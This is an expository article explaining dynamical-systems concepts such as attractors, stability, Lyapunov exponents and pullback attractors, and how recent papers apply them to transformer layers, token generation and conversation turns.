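# Attractors in transformer language models: dynamics across layers, tokens and conversation turns

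## What do attractor, fixed point and stability mean?

Dynamical systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule acts on something repeatedly. In this theory, an attractor is, roughly, a set of states that nearby states approach in the long run. Researchers now apply this and other terms from the theory to large language models and the text they produce. For example, Chytas and Singh (2026) write in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* that "layers act as contractive mappings toward concept-specific Attractors". A concept here is a subject such as the Python programming language or the world of *The Lord of the Rings*. The questions "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have few words in common, yet they lead to nearly the same internal vectors at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. This similarity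 alone is not enough to make the quoted claim true.

### What a transformer does

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a part that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

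After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A sampler picks one token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The model then runs all its layers again on the longer text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a survey of about 200 papers, treats both the passage through the layers and the growth of the text as dynamical systems, each with its own time variable.

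### States, maps and fixed points

A dynamical system consists of a state and an update map. The update map is the rule that turns the present state into the next one: *x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ). The state is all the present information about the system needed to determine what happens next, or at least the probabilities, given the update map and any later input.

A system's state must include everything needed to determine what happens next. The height of a thrown ball is not a state, because a ball at two metres may be rising or falling. Height is an observable, a quantity computed from the state that leaves part of it out. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) describes false answers as "a locally stable attractor basin" and posits an effective map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the same layer one token later. The vector at that layer is also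 only an observable, because attention reads the earlier tokens too, and two runs with identical vectors there can diverge if the text before them differs.

A map in one variable illustrates most of the other terms. Starting from 10, the map *F*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 1 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and later values keep approaching 2 without reaching it. The number 2 is a fixed point, a state that the map leaves unchanged, and can be found by solving *x* = 0.5*x* + 1. The distance from 2 starts at 8 and halves with each step, so after *n* steps it is 8 × 0.5ⁿ, which is less than 0.01 by the tenth step.

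The halving comes from the derivative of the map, which is 0.5 everywhere. A small displacement from the fixed point halves at every step, so the fixed point is stable. The map *F*(*x*) = 2*x* − 2 also has its fixed point at 2, but its derivative is 2. A state that starts at exactly 2 stays there, while one that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and further away. For a smooth map of one variable, nearby states approach a fixed point if the derivative there is between −1 and 1, and move away if it is below −1 or above 1. When the state is a vector, the derivative becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, and the fixed point is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have absolute value below 1.

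In mathematics, "stable" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. A set is Liapunov stable if states that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if they also approach it. Under the identity map, which leaves every number unchanged, each number is a Liapunov stable fixed point, but nearby numbers don't move toward it. The persistence of a state is therefore weak evidence that it attracts other states.

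A periodic orbit is a sequence of states that repeats exactly after a set number of steps. For example, the map *F*(*x*) = 4 − *x* sends 10 to −6 and −6 back to 10. Nearby states don't converge to this orbit, since a start at 11 alternates between 11 and −7 instead. The logistic map, *F*(*x*) = μ*x*(1 − *x*), has a periodic orbit that does attract other states when μ is 3.2. Almost every start between 0 and 1 ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799.

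The basin of an attractor is the set of all starting states that converge to it. Under *F*(*x*) = *x*²(3 − 2*x*), starting at 0.4 gives 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and so on towards 0, while starting at 0.6 gives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and so on towards 1. Both 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points, and the unstable fixed point at 0.5 is the border between their basins. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) uses the term "basins" for regions of a model's activation space and finds that the region for English spans a much larger angle than those for other languages. Showing that these regions are basins in the mathematical sense would also require identifying where the states in each one end up.

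The Lyapunov exponent carries the derivative test over from a single point to a whole trajectory. At each step the map multiplies a tiny gap between two neighbouring states by some factor, and the exponent is the average of the logarithms of these factors. For 0.5*x* + 1 every factor is 0.5, so the exponent is ln 0.5, about −0.69. For the logistic map at μ = 4 it is about +0.69 for almost every start. The gap then doubles on average at each step, and a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole interval in about 20 steps. Bounded motion that never repeats and has a positive exponent is chaos. Farid gives the version for vectors and a limited number of steps *K*:

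Λ_K = (1/*K*) log σ_max(*DF*(*u*_{K−1}) ⋯ *DF*(*u*₀))

Here *DF* is the Jacobian at each state along the way, and σ_max is the largest factor by which their product stretches any direction.

A chaotic system can have an attractor. Its states may approach a set from outside while moving apart from one another within it, as happens with the fractal sets called strange attractors.

### What an attractor has to be

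A claim that something is an attractor, in the ordinary sense of the word, involves four conditions:

- The same map acts at every step.
- It acts without end, since the definition concerns where states go in the long run.
- The attractor is an invariant set: the map sends it exactly onto itself, *F*(*A*) = *A*.
- The set has a neighbourhood from which every starting state approaches it.

A transformer has only a finite number of layers, between 6 and about 100 by Farid's count. Farid concludes that finite-time versions have to replace notions such as attractor and Lyapunov exponent for dynamics across layers. A short run is also not enough to tell an attractor from a metastable state, which holds trajectories for a very long time before they leave.

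Invariance, the condition that a map sends a set exactly onto itself, is easy to overlook. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on iterated maps, uses three conditions for an attracting set (invariance, Liapunov stability and an attracted neighbourhood) and shows by examples that they are independent. Under *F*(*x*) = *x*/2, every number approaches the interval from −1 to 1, and numbers that start close to the interval stay close to it. But the interval is not invariant, because the map sends it onto the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Each further step halves the interval again, and 0 is the only point that lies in all of the resulting intervals. A region that states enter and stay in may therefore be much larger than the attractor inside it, or may contain no attractor.

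The neighbourhood condition requires a measure of distance. For vectors, angle and straight-line distance are obvious choices, although they can give different answers. Sequences of tokens are discrete, so researchers have to decide which texts count as close. If no two different texts count as close, each set of texts is its own neighbourhood, and any text that a model repeats forever meets the condition trivially.

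Textbooks and papers do not all define "attractor" the same way. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found "no agreement as to the most useful definition" and traced the disagreement through some thirty years of papers. Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert (1964) required that all orbits in a neighbourhood approach the set, but not that they stay close to it on the way. Most later writers added some form of stability. Guckenheimer (1976) required only stability, so a point that attracts nothing can qualify. McGehee (1998) notes that some authors use "attracting set" for what he calls an "attractor", and reserve "attractor" for sets with further properties.

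Milnor's own definition replaces the neighbourhood with a measure, which generalises length and volume. A closed set is an attractor if the starting states that converge to it have positive measure, and if no smaller closed set within it attracts the same states, up to a set of measure zero. This means that a starting state picked at random has some chance of converging to the attractor. Milnor's definition can disagree with those that require stability. On a circle, the map θ → θ + 1 − cos θ moves every point forward except zero. Every other point approaches zero from behind, so a point just ahead of zero first has to travel round the circle. Zero is therefore the only attractor by Milnor's definition, but it isn't stable. A more extreme example is *x* → *x*² − 1.401155…, for which almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to a single set of disconnected points, although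 there are starting points arbitrarily close to every point in the interval that never do.

Running a model on a sample of prompts and counting how many end in the same place gives evidence about attractors in Milnor's sense, relative to how the prompts were chosen. Nudging one state and watching whether it comes back gives evidence about a neighbourhood of that state. Under both definitions, the word "attractor" only describes where typical orbits go and doesn't imply that anything pulls them there. A footnote in *Attraction and Repulsion* says that some evolutionary biologists objected to the word because it suggested to them a supernatural or purposeful mechanism.

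Chytas and Singh's sentence is a strong claim by these standards. A contractive map shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, such a map on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state approaches it. A single contractive map therefore cannot have one attractor for Tolkien and another for Python. Chytas and Singh avoid this problem by fitting a separate map for each concept. Each map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and applying it repeatedly should carry the concept's vectors from layer 0 to the layer where they gather. Because they require each fitted map to be contractive, it has an attractor by construction.

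For the model itself, they instead show that the average distance between prompts on one subject is much smaller at the gathering layer than at the start. When they need an attractor in practice, they use the mean of the vectors at that layer (24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages). Later layers then process the vectors into a prediction. To prove the sentence literally true, one would have to show that the layers themselves shrink distances around the set, and that the set would stay where it is if the layers kept acting on it.

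### Autonomous, time-varying and driven systems

All the examples so far are autonomous systems, meaning that their update map never changes and they receive no outside input. A system is time-varying if its map differs from step to step, which is usually written *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ), as in Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen. The result of several steps may then depend on which step the system starts from. Layers with different weights are an example of a time-varying system. A system is driven if it receives new input from outside as it runs, as a conversation does when the user sends a message. Mathematicians commonly call both kinds of system "non-autonomous".

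The familiar terms can fail when the map changes from step to step. Suppose the map in the first example alternates between 0.5*x* + 1, whose fixed point is 2, and 0.5*x* + 2, whose fixed point is 4. From 10 the values run 6, 5, 3.5, 3.75, 2.88, 3.44, and they end up alternating between about 2.67 and 3.33 instead of settling at 2 or 4. An equilibrium of a non-autonomous system has to be an equilibrium at every moment, and *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) remarks that questions of stability therefore shift from fixed points to solutions that change over time.

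Adding variables to the state can turn a time-varying system into an autonomous one. *Pell and Clapeyron Words as Stable Trajectories in Dynamical Systems* (2017) does this for a forced chemical oscillator. In the alternating example, adding a variable that records which map comes next turns the alternation into an ordinary periodic orbit. This method helps less when the maps never repeat, because the extra variable is then a step counter that grows forever, so the enlarged system has no fixed point.

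The system becomes driven if a die supplies the constant at each step: *x*ₖ₊₁ = 0.5*x*ₖ + *u*ₖ, where *u*ₖ is the latest throw. The value never settles but keeps varying between 2 and 12. If two copies start at 10 and 0 and receive the same throws, the throws cancel out of the difference between them, which falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. After ten steps the copies agree to within 0.01. Mathematicians call it contraction when the distance between two states shrinks as the same maps act on both. Grüne and Kloeden (2001), in *Discretization, inflation and perturbation of attractors*, call the autonomous concept of an attractor generally too restrictive for non-autonomous systems, and the field has developed replacements, including the pullback attractor.

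"Autonomous" means something else for AI agents. An autonomous agent is a program that works for a long time without human instructions. In the mathematical sense it is a driven system, because the web pages, files and error messages it reads as it works are new input.

### Clustering, convergence and recurrence

Three weaker observations are often called attraction. One is that states form clusters. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) measures "attractor structure" with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The scores stay well above zero across 40 sampler settings. But a silhouette score doesn't measure motion. A map that leaves every state unchanged would preserve any initial clusters and give the same score at every step.

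Despite its title, *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) explicitly makes "a geometric claim" about where documents lie and leaves open whether the layers draw individual states to a fixed point. The experiment compares a long description of an AI agent's identity and seven paraphrases of it with descriptions of seven other agents. Each document is represented by the average of its token vectors. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the mean cosine distance, a measure of the angle between vectors, is 0.0070 among the original and its paraphrases and 0.0221 between them and the other agents' descriptions. This separation disappears when Vasilenko uses only the last token's vector.

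Trajectories may also converge on each other, which does involve motion and is closer to attraction. In three small models, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) finds that an index of convergence between related texts is near zero in the early layers and rises sharply from the middle of the network. Even exact convergence does not establish a fixed point, because two trajectories can approach each other while both keep moving, as the two copies with the die do.

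The choice of distance measure can also make vectors appear to converge. Adding (10, 10) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) reduces the angle between them from 90 degrees to about 5, but leaves the straight-line distance unchanged. Layers that add a large common component to every vector would likewise reduce any distance based on angles. In Vasilenko's data, the unrelated documents also get closer between layers 8 and 24, from 0.0260 to 0.0221, though proportionally less than the paraphrases do.

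Outputs also recur. Models that decode greedily or at a low temperature (with little randomness) can repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, and repeated paraphrasing can produce texts that alternate between two versions. Such text is an observable, and an observable can repeat when the state does not. For example, under *F*(*x*) = *x* + 1 the state grows forever, but its remainder after division by 3 cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Similarly, as long as the model's context includes all earlier text, the state during generation is the whole text so far. Each new token makes it longer, so it never returns to an earlier value. Farid therefore treats statements about loops and attractors in generated text as statements about the most recent tokens only.

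## What evolves across layers, across tokens and across conversation turns?

A language model in use runs through three nested sequences: layers, tokens and conversation turns. Each turn contains many generated tokens, and each generated token requires a full pass through the layers. The sequences differ in what counts as the state, whether the update map stays the same, and where randomness and outside input enter. GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) processing the prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate all three. Its tokenizer splits the prompt into five tokens, one for each word.

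### Layers

GPT-2 small first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. Stacked as rows, the five sums form a 5 × 768 matrix, or 3,840 numbers. This matrix, *H*(0), is the starting state of the pass. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes each later state as

*H*(*l*) = *B*ₗ(*H*(*l* − 1)), for *l* = 1, …, *L*

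Here *B*ₗ is layer *l*, and *L* is 12 in GPT-2 small. The attention part of each layer has twelve heads, each working with 64 numbers per token, and the per-token part expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768. The state therefore stays at 3,840 numbers through all twelve steps. The 768 numbers in the bottom row are then used to compute a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

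The forward pass involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same scores, apart from small numerical differences between runs on real hardware. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites evidence that these differences can change the generated text.

When all five positions are taken together, the pass is time-varying because the twelve layers have different weights. It is not driven, because the prompt enters only once, as *H*(0), and each layer's only input is the output of the layer before.

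*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for steering a model by optimising its input, editing its parameters or intervening on its activations. In dynamical terms, optimising the input changes the starting state, and editing the parameters changes the update map. Intervening on activations, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 6, makes the forward pass a driven system, meaning one that receives outside input as it runs.

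The description also changes if one follows a single token instead of the whole matrix. At each layer, the row for "is" depends on the rows of the four earlier tokens through attention. Those rows are outside input to it, so its stream is driven as well as time-varying. If the prompt says "Spain" instead of "France", the row for "is" starts from the same 768 numbers, since neither the token nor its position has changed, and it goes through the same twelve layers. But it has to end at a different vector for the model to predict "Madrid" rather than "Paris". The vector of one token is therefore not a state in the strict sense, even within a single pass.

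The attention mask lets this influence pass only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the rows for "The", "capital" and "of" are identical in the two prompts at every layer. The first token receives no information from other tokens, so its stream is the only one not driven by others.

Jaca and colleagues call a single token's path through the layers "vertical" and describe it as non-autonomous because each layer has its own weights. The path would still be non-autonomous if all the layers had the same weights, because the other tokens act as outside input.

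### Tokens

On the next timescale the state is the text itself. Pakniyat writes the update as

*s*(*t* + 1) = Π(*s*(*t*) ∘ *w*(*t* + 1))

The sampler draws the token *w*(*t* + 1) from the next-token probabilities that the model computes from the text *s*(*t*), and ∘ appends this token to the text. If the text is longer than 1,024 tokens, the most that GPT-2 small can process at once, the operator Π keeps only the last 1,024.

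In the example, *s*(0) is the five-token prompt. There are about 3.2 × 10²³ possible texts of that length, so about 78 bits are enough to specify one. The 3,840 numbers in *H*(0) contain no more information than this, because the model computes them from the text. Texts are discrete, while the vectors in the layers can vary continuously.

If the sampler draws "Paris", *s*(1) has six tokens. The next pass starts from a new *H*(0) with six rows and 4,608 numbers, rather than continuing from *H*(12), where the last pass ended. The sampler has added only the choice of one token. Programs store the attention keys and values for the first five rows to avoid repeating the work for those rows, and Pakniyat proves that this key-value cache gives the same result.

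The weights don't change during generation, so the same update map acts at every step. Its outcome is random unless decoding is greedy. The prompt counts as the starting state, and no further input arrives while the model generates. Generation ends when the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit, so the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. Without these stopping rules, generation could continue indefinitely. Pakniyat uses the 1,024-token limit on the context to prove results about the long run, including that greedy text must eventually repeat.

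In the terminology of dynamical systems, generation with fixed weights and fixed sampler settings is nonlinear but not time-varying, although some papers call it time-varying. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) does so after comparing a transformer with a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the next vector as a weighted sum of earlier ones plus noise. The weights in a standard autoregression are constant, while a transformer's attention coefficients change with the generation step and the preceding text. But the preceding text is the state, and its length gives the step, so the coefficients depend only on the state. A fixed map can have such coefficients. For example, the map *F*(*x*) = *x*² multiplies *x* by a coefficient equal to *x*. Starting from 0.9, the coefficient is 0.9 at the first step, 0.81 at the second and about 0.66 at the third, while the rule stays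 the same.

Jaca and colleagues describe generation with vectors instead of text. Their state *H*ₜ is a window of hidden vectors, one per token, and their update *H*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*H*ₜ) drops the oldest vector and appends a new one. The update is deterministic, so it fits greedy decoding. They follow only the newest token's vector at a fixed layer, which they call a "horizontal" trajectory. In the example, it would go from the vector for "is" to the vector for "Paris". The model computes the second vector layer by layer from a new token's embedding, with the earlier tokens as context, rather than by transforming the first vector. A horizontal trajectory is therefore a series of observations of the system, and the distance between successive points partly reflects which words happen to be adjacent.

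### Turns

On the slowest timescale, one step adds or replaces a whole message. In an ordinary chat the conversation after turn *j* is

*c*(*j* + 1) = *c*(*j*) ∘ *r*(*j*) ∘ *u*(*j*)

where *r*(*j*) is the model's reply and *u*(*j*) is the next message from outside. Suppose the reply in the example is "Paris" and a full stop, and a person then writes "And of Spain?" GPT-2 small isn't a chat model, but the bookkeeping would be the same. The reply adds two tokens and the person four, so the state grows from 5 tokens to 11, and the next pass through the layers starts from 8,448 numbers. The two tokens of the reply took two passes, or 24 applications of a layer.

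Turns vary widely in how many tokens they use. *SOMA* (2026), a paper on serving long conversations more efficiently, examined token use in open-ended chats, medical consultations, price negotiations and role-play with several characters. In all four, token use was high in the early turns, which usually introduce the task and its constraints, and then fell to a lower level with a long tail. The standard serving method processes the full history with every new request, so even a short message late in a conversation produces a large state.

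Not every loop keeps the history. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies loops in which each text replaces the one before:

*a*(*t* + 1) = LLM(*P*(*a*(*t*)))

*P* inserts the current text into a fixed prompt template, such as an instruction to rewrite it, and each step calls the model once. If the example followed this rule, the state after the first turn would be only the two-token reply, without the question about France. The loop is closed because the template never changes and there is no other input. The paper tracks the loop by converting each text into an embedding, which is an observable.

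The choice between appending and replacing can decide the outcome of an experiment. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the output of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini back to it for 30 steps, injected some text partway, and compared the end of each run with that of a matching run without the injection. When each text replaced the last, almost every injection led to a different final cluster of texts, but in that set-up the injected text became the next state and overwrote the old one. When Kaplanski showed the model the injection for one step without storing it as the next state, only 12 to 32% of runs ended in a different cluster, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from the update rule, not from the model's response to the text.

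Memory limits are part of the update rule too. In Kaplanski's main experiments with appended text, the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, so an injection could drop out of the state before the run ended. In other experiments, it kept everything, up to the model's limit of 128,000 tokens.

The randomness of a turn includes every random draw made during the reply. Whether the system is driven by outside input depends on where the other messages come from and what is counted as part of the system. A person's messages are outside input, because the transcript doesn't record what the person knows or wants. Tools are similar because they can have their own state. If a program edits files, for example, the same command can return different results before and after an edit. In self-play, two instances of the same model talk to each other. Each receives input from the other, but the pair forms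 a closed loop. The pair's state has to include both contexts, since the two instances may start with different instructions.

The table collects these properties. Its entries for tokens assume fixed sampler settings.

| | Layers | Tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Vectors at all token positions | Text in the context | Conversation so far, or the latest text if each one replaces the last |
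| Update map | A different layer at each step | Append one token, with the same weights at every step | Append or substitute a whole message |
| Number of steps | Fixed: 12 in GPT-2 small | Until a stop token or length limit | Open; 30 in Kaplanski's main loops |
| Randomness | None, apart from hardware effects | The draw of each token; none in greedy decoding | All draws within a reply, and any in the other party's messages |
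| Outside input | None after the prompt; for one token's stream alone, the earlier tokens | None during generation | Messages from people or tools; none in a closed loop |
| State in the example | 3,840 numbers in the first pass | 5 tokens, then 6, then 7 | 5 tokens, then 11 |
| Type of system | Time-varying, not driven | Autonomous, with a random update | Driven, or a closed loop |

### Other ways to divide the process

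Authors divide the timescales differently. Pakniyat also uses three, but the third counts switches between generating text and using a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. When the model produces a token that calls a tool, generation stops, the tool runs, and an encoded version of its result joins the text in a single jump. In his account, layers follow one another at the speed of the hardware, tokens arrive at nearly regular intervals, and switches come at irregular times that nobody knows in advance. He calls the switch to a tool "autonomous", which in this branch of control theory means that the state itself triggers it, without an outside command, although the tool's result is still outside input.

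A person's message would fit the same scheme if the person counted as a tool. The scheme has no separate category for conversations in which a model replies without using tools, or for loops that replace the whole text.

Pakniyat separates the indices because control-theory papers "routinely conflate" the pass through the layers with the generation of text. A pass applies twelve different maps once each and stops, while generation applies one random map repeatedly for as long as the text continues. A theorem about the long run may apply to generation, but it doesn't apply to a pass. Evidence that the layers bring two vectors closer together also does not imply that the generated text will settle down.

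Pakniyat cites no paper that makes this mistake, so the word "routinely" rests on his own reading. His nearby criticisms are more specific. One is of *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) by Bhargava and colleagues, which treats prompting as a control problem. According to Pakniyat, it reduces the whole stack of layers to a single operator, and it treats the controller's text as a newly arriving token in one place and as part of the starting state in another. The same text can be either, depending on when one starts counting, but an analysis has to choose one. He also says that studies of layers in continuous time often leave out normalisation and the per-token networks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings.

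This criticism doesn't apply to every recent paper. Jaca and colleagues distinguish between vertical and horizontal trajectories. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), on weather forecasting with transformers, uses *t* for successive forecasts and a continuous variable *s* for depth within one pass. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies change across turns and models conversational drift as a bounded random process that interventions can influence.

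Farid also separates layers from generation, but his third "clock" is training. Its state is the model's full set of weights, millions to billions of numbers, and each optimizer step changes them slightly to reduce the error on a batch of data. Training is driven, because new batches keep arriving, and time-varying, because the learning rate usually follows a schedule. Unlike a turn, which contains many tokens, training changes the maps that layers and generation apply. The weights are fixed during generation, so a description of a finished model in use can leave training out.

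Farid's survey includes a dictionary of fifteen terms from nonlinear dynamics, with the evidence for using each one on each clock. "Proved" means proved for some mathematical model of the process, which may be much simpler than a real transformer. The rows closest to the question of attractors are these:

| Term | Layers | Training | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Proved, measured | Measured | Measured |
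| Linear stability | Proved, measured | Measured | Measured |
| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Periodic orbit | No study found | Proved | Measured |
| Basin of attraction | Measured | Measured | Conjectured |
| Metastable state | Proved | Proved, measured | Conjectured |
| Phase transition (an abrupt change of behaviour at a critical setting) | No study found | Proved, measured | Measured |
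| Escape from a stable state through noise | No study found | Proved | Proved, measured |

Of the fifteen terms, six have no entry for layers, four have none for generation and one has none for training. Farid treats most of these gaps as open research questions. However, he attributes the missing layer entry for phase transitions to the small, fixed number of layers, which leaves no long-run limit in which a change could become sharp. He also warns that fixed points, stability and Lyapunov exponents mean different things in the three settings. For layers they describe one short trajectory, for training the long-run behaviour of an optimizer, and for generation a random process.

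The evidence behind an entry can be weaker than its label suggests. Basins across layers were measured in simple fully connected classifiers, not in language models. The label for Lyapunov exponents in generation refers to experiments in which similar runs drift apart, but Farid says elsewhere in the survey that nobody has yet measured this exponent for language models.

Farid does not treat conversation turns as a separate timescale. He groups repeated paraphrasing, where a model rewrites a whole text again and again, with loops in which a model repeats a phrase within one text, and lists both under generation. The two have different update rules. A phrase loop adds one token at a time to a text that still contains the earlier repetitions, whereas a paraphrasing loop that passes on only the latest version discards the original text.

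## Can a system that keeps receiving input have an attractor?

A driven system can have an attractor, but the attractor usually moves. It consists of a state, or a set of states, for each moment, and depends on the input. A conversation with a person is a driven system, but a system with a single variable is enough to show the idea.

Take the map *x*ₖ₊₁ = 0.5*x*ₖ + *u*ₖ, which received throws of a die in the first section, and let the inputs be 1, 3 and −2. Two runs that start at 0 and 8 go as follows:

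| | Start | After input 1 | After input 3 | After input −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 |
| Second run | 8 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

As with the die, the shared input cancels out of the difference between the two runs, so the gap halves at every step even though neither run settles. If all we know is that the two runs became alike, we can conclude that the effect of the starting state was fading, but not that the system was coming to rest.

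The runs converge to a sequence that the inputs determine. After many steps, the state is the latest input, plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on, plus a remnant of the starting state that halves each time. In a system that had always been running, the remnant would be gone:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ + 0.5*u*ₖ₋₁ + 0.25*u*ₖ₋₂ + …

This sequence of states is an entire solution, which *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) defines as a sequence that obeys the update rule at every moment, past and future. If the inputs are bounded, it is the only entire solution that stays bounded. The distance between it and any other entire solution doubles with each step back in time.

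The solution depends on earlier inputs as well as the three in the table. If the earlier inputs were all 0, the solution passes through 0 and follows the first run. If they were all 4, it passes through 8 and follows the second. Older inputs matter less, and an input ten steps older than the latest one has a weight of about 0.001.

*Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of forgetting that researchers often treat as interchangeable. In state forgetting, two runs with different starting states and the same input become alike. In input forgetting, two runs whose inputs differed only in the past become alike as the shared recent input gets longer. The map 0.5*x* + *u* has both properties.

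### Pullback and forward attraction

Whether a 100-step run starts now or started 100 steps ago matters for a driven system, because the inputs are different, but not for an autonomous one. A driven system's run can therefore be lengthened in two distinct ways, by ending it later or by starting it earlier.

Forward attraction fixes the starting time and follows the run into the future, whereas pullback attraction fixes the present and starts the run ever earlier. Suppose the present is the moment after the input −2, all inputs before the 1 were 0, and every run starts from the value 8. A run that starts one step before the present ends at 2, and runs that start two, three, four, five and six steps before it end at 1.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0 and −0.125. These results approach −0.25, the present value of the entire solution.

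A pullback attractor is a family of closed, bounded sets *A*ₙ, one for each moment *n*. The update at each moment maps the current set exactly onto the next one, and the state at any fixed moment *n* approaches *A*ₙ as the run's starting point is moved further into the past. A forward attractor is also a family of sets, each mapped onto the next, but the distance between a run and the current set must shrink to zero as the run continues. *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations* (2022) notes that a pullback attractor is unique under a suitable compactness condition, while forward attractors need not be.

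Climate researchers use pullback attractors because the forcing of the climate changes over time. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) illustrates the effect of rising greenhouse gas emissions with the equation d*x*/d*t* = −α*x* + σ*t*, where α and σ are positive. The pullback attractor is a single state that moves along the line (σ/α)(*t* − 1/α). No run stays bounded as time goes on, so the usual forward limit doesn't exist, but every run approaches the moving line exponentially fast. If the forcing is *b* sin *t* instead, the attractor is a wave with the same period, and both pullback and forward attraction hold.

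The two kinds can disagree because pullback attraction depends on past inputs and forward attraction on future ones. Ceni and colleagues show this with an example from Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = tanh(*u*ₖ*x*ₖ / (1 + |*x*ₖ|))

The function tanh is S-shaped and keeps its output between −1 and 1. The input is 2/3 at every step before time 0 and 1.5 from then on. Zero is always a fixed point, and the derivative there equals the input. Small distances from zero therefore shrink by a third at each step before time 0 and grow by half at each step afterwards. The constant sequence of zeros is the pullback attractor, even at late times, because a run that starts early enough has as many shrinking steps as it needs to offset the later growth. But a run that starts at time 0 with any value other than zero ends near 0.41 or −0.41.

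If the two inputs come in the opposite order, all runs converge to zero over time, but the pullback attractor at time 0 is the interval from about −0.41 to 0.41. Any entire solution inside the pullback attractor is then a forward attractor, so forward attractors need not be unique.

*Tracking nonautonomous attractors in singularly perturbed systems of ODEs* (2024) calls forward and pullback dynamics "in general unrelated". The survey *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) presents pullback attraction as the natural generalisation of ordinary attraction to systems that change with time, and the lack of forward attraction as a key drawback. This drawback is serious for anyone predicting what a running system will do, because a pullback attractor describes where a long past has brought the system, and further input can drive neighbouring states away from it.

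### The echo state property and the echo index

Much of the work on attractors in systems that receive input concerns recurrent neural networks. Such a network keeps a vector as its state and updates it with the same weights each time an input arrives. In a simple version, the new state is tanh(*Wx* + *Vu*), where *x* is the old state, *u* is the input, *W* and *V* are weight matrices, and tanh acts on each entry separately.

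Herbert Jaeger introduced the echo state property in 2001 as a condition for such networks to respond reliably. In Ceni and colleagues' version, a network has the property for a given input sequence if that sequence has exactly one entire solution. The state is then an "echo" of the inputs and does not depend on where the network started. The property implies pullback attraction, but the tanh example shows it does not guarantee forward attraction for a single input sequence.

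The two agree if the property holds for every input sequence with values in some closed, bounded set. Any stretch of future input is then also the recent past of some other permitted sequence, so a failure in the future of one sequence would show up in the past of another. The tanh example doesn't meet this stronger condition, because with a constant input of 1.5 the map has three fixed points, each of which is an entire solution.

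A network can also have more than one reliable response to the same input. Ceni and colleagues give the example of a network that adds a stream of whole numbers and outputs the remainder after division by *N*. The same stream must produce *N* different outputs, depending on the starting number. Their echo index counts the stable responses to a given input sequence. Each response is an entire solution that attracts a neighbourhood of itself at a guaranteed rate that doesn't depend on the starting time, so it attracts in both the pullback and the forward sense. The responses must stay a minimum distance apart and together attract almost all starting states. If no finite set of responses meets these conditions, for example because there is a chaotic attractor, the index is indefinite.

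An echo index of 1 differs slightly from the echo state property. The tanh example has the property but no echo index, because its only entire solution repels nearby states after time 0. A network with an index of 1 may also lack the property, because it may have other entire solutions that only a negligible set of starting states reach.

One of their examples is a network with two numbers as its state and two possible inputs, (0.25, 0.15) and (−0.25, −0.15), which arrive in random order with equal probability. The two numbers don't affect each other:

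*x*₁ → 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25 tanh(0.5*x*₁ ± 0.25)

*x*₂ → 0.75*x*₂ + 0.25 tanh(1.5*x*₂ ± 0.15)

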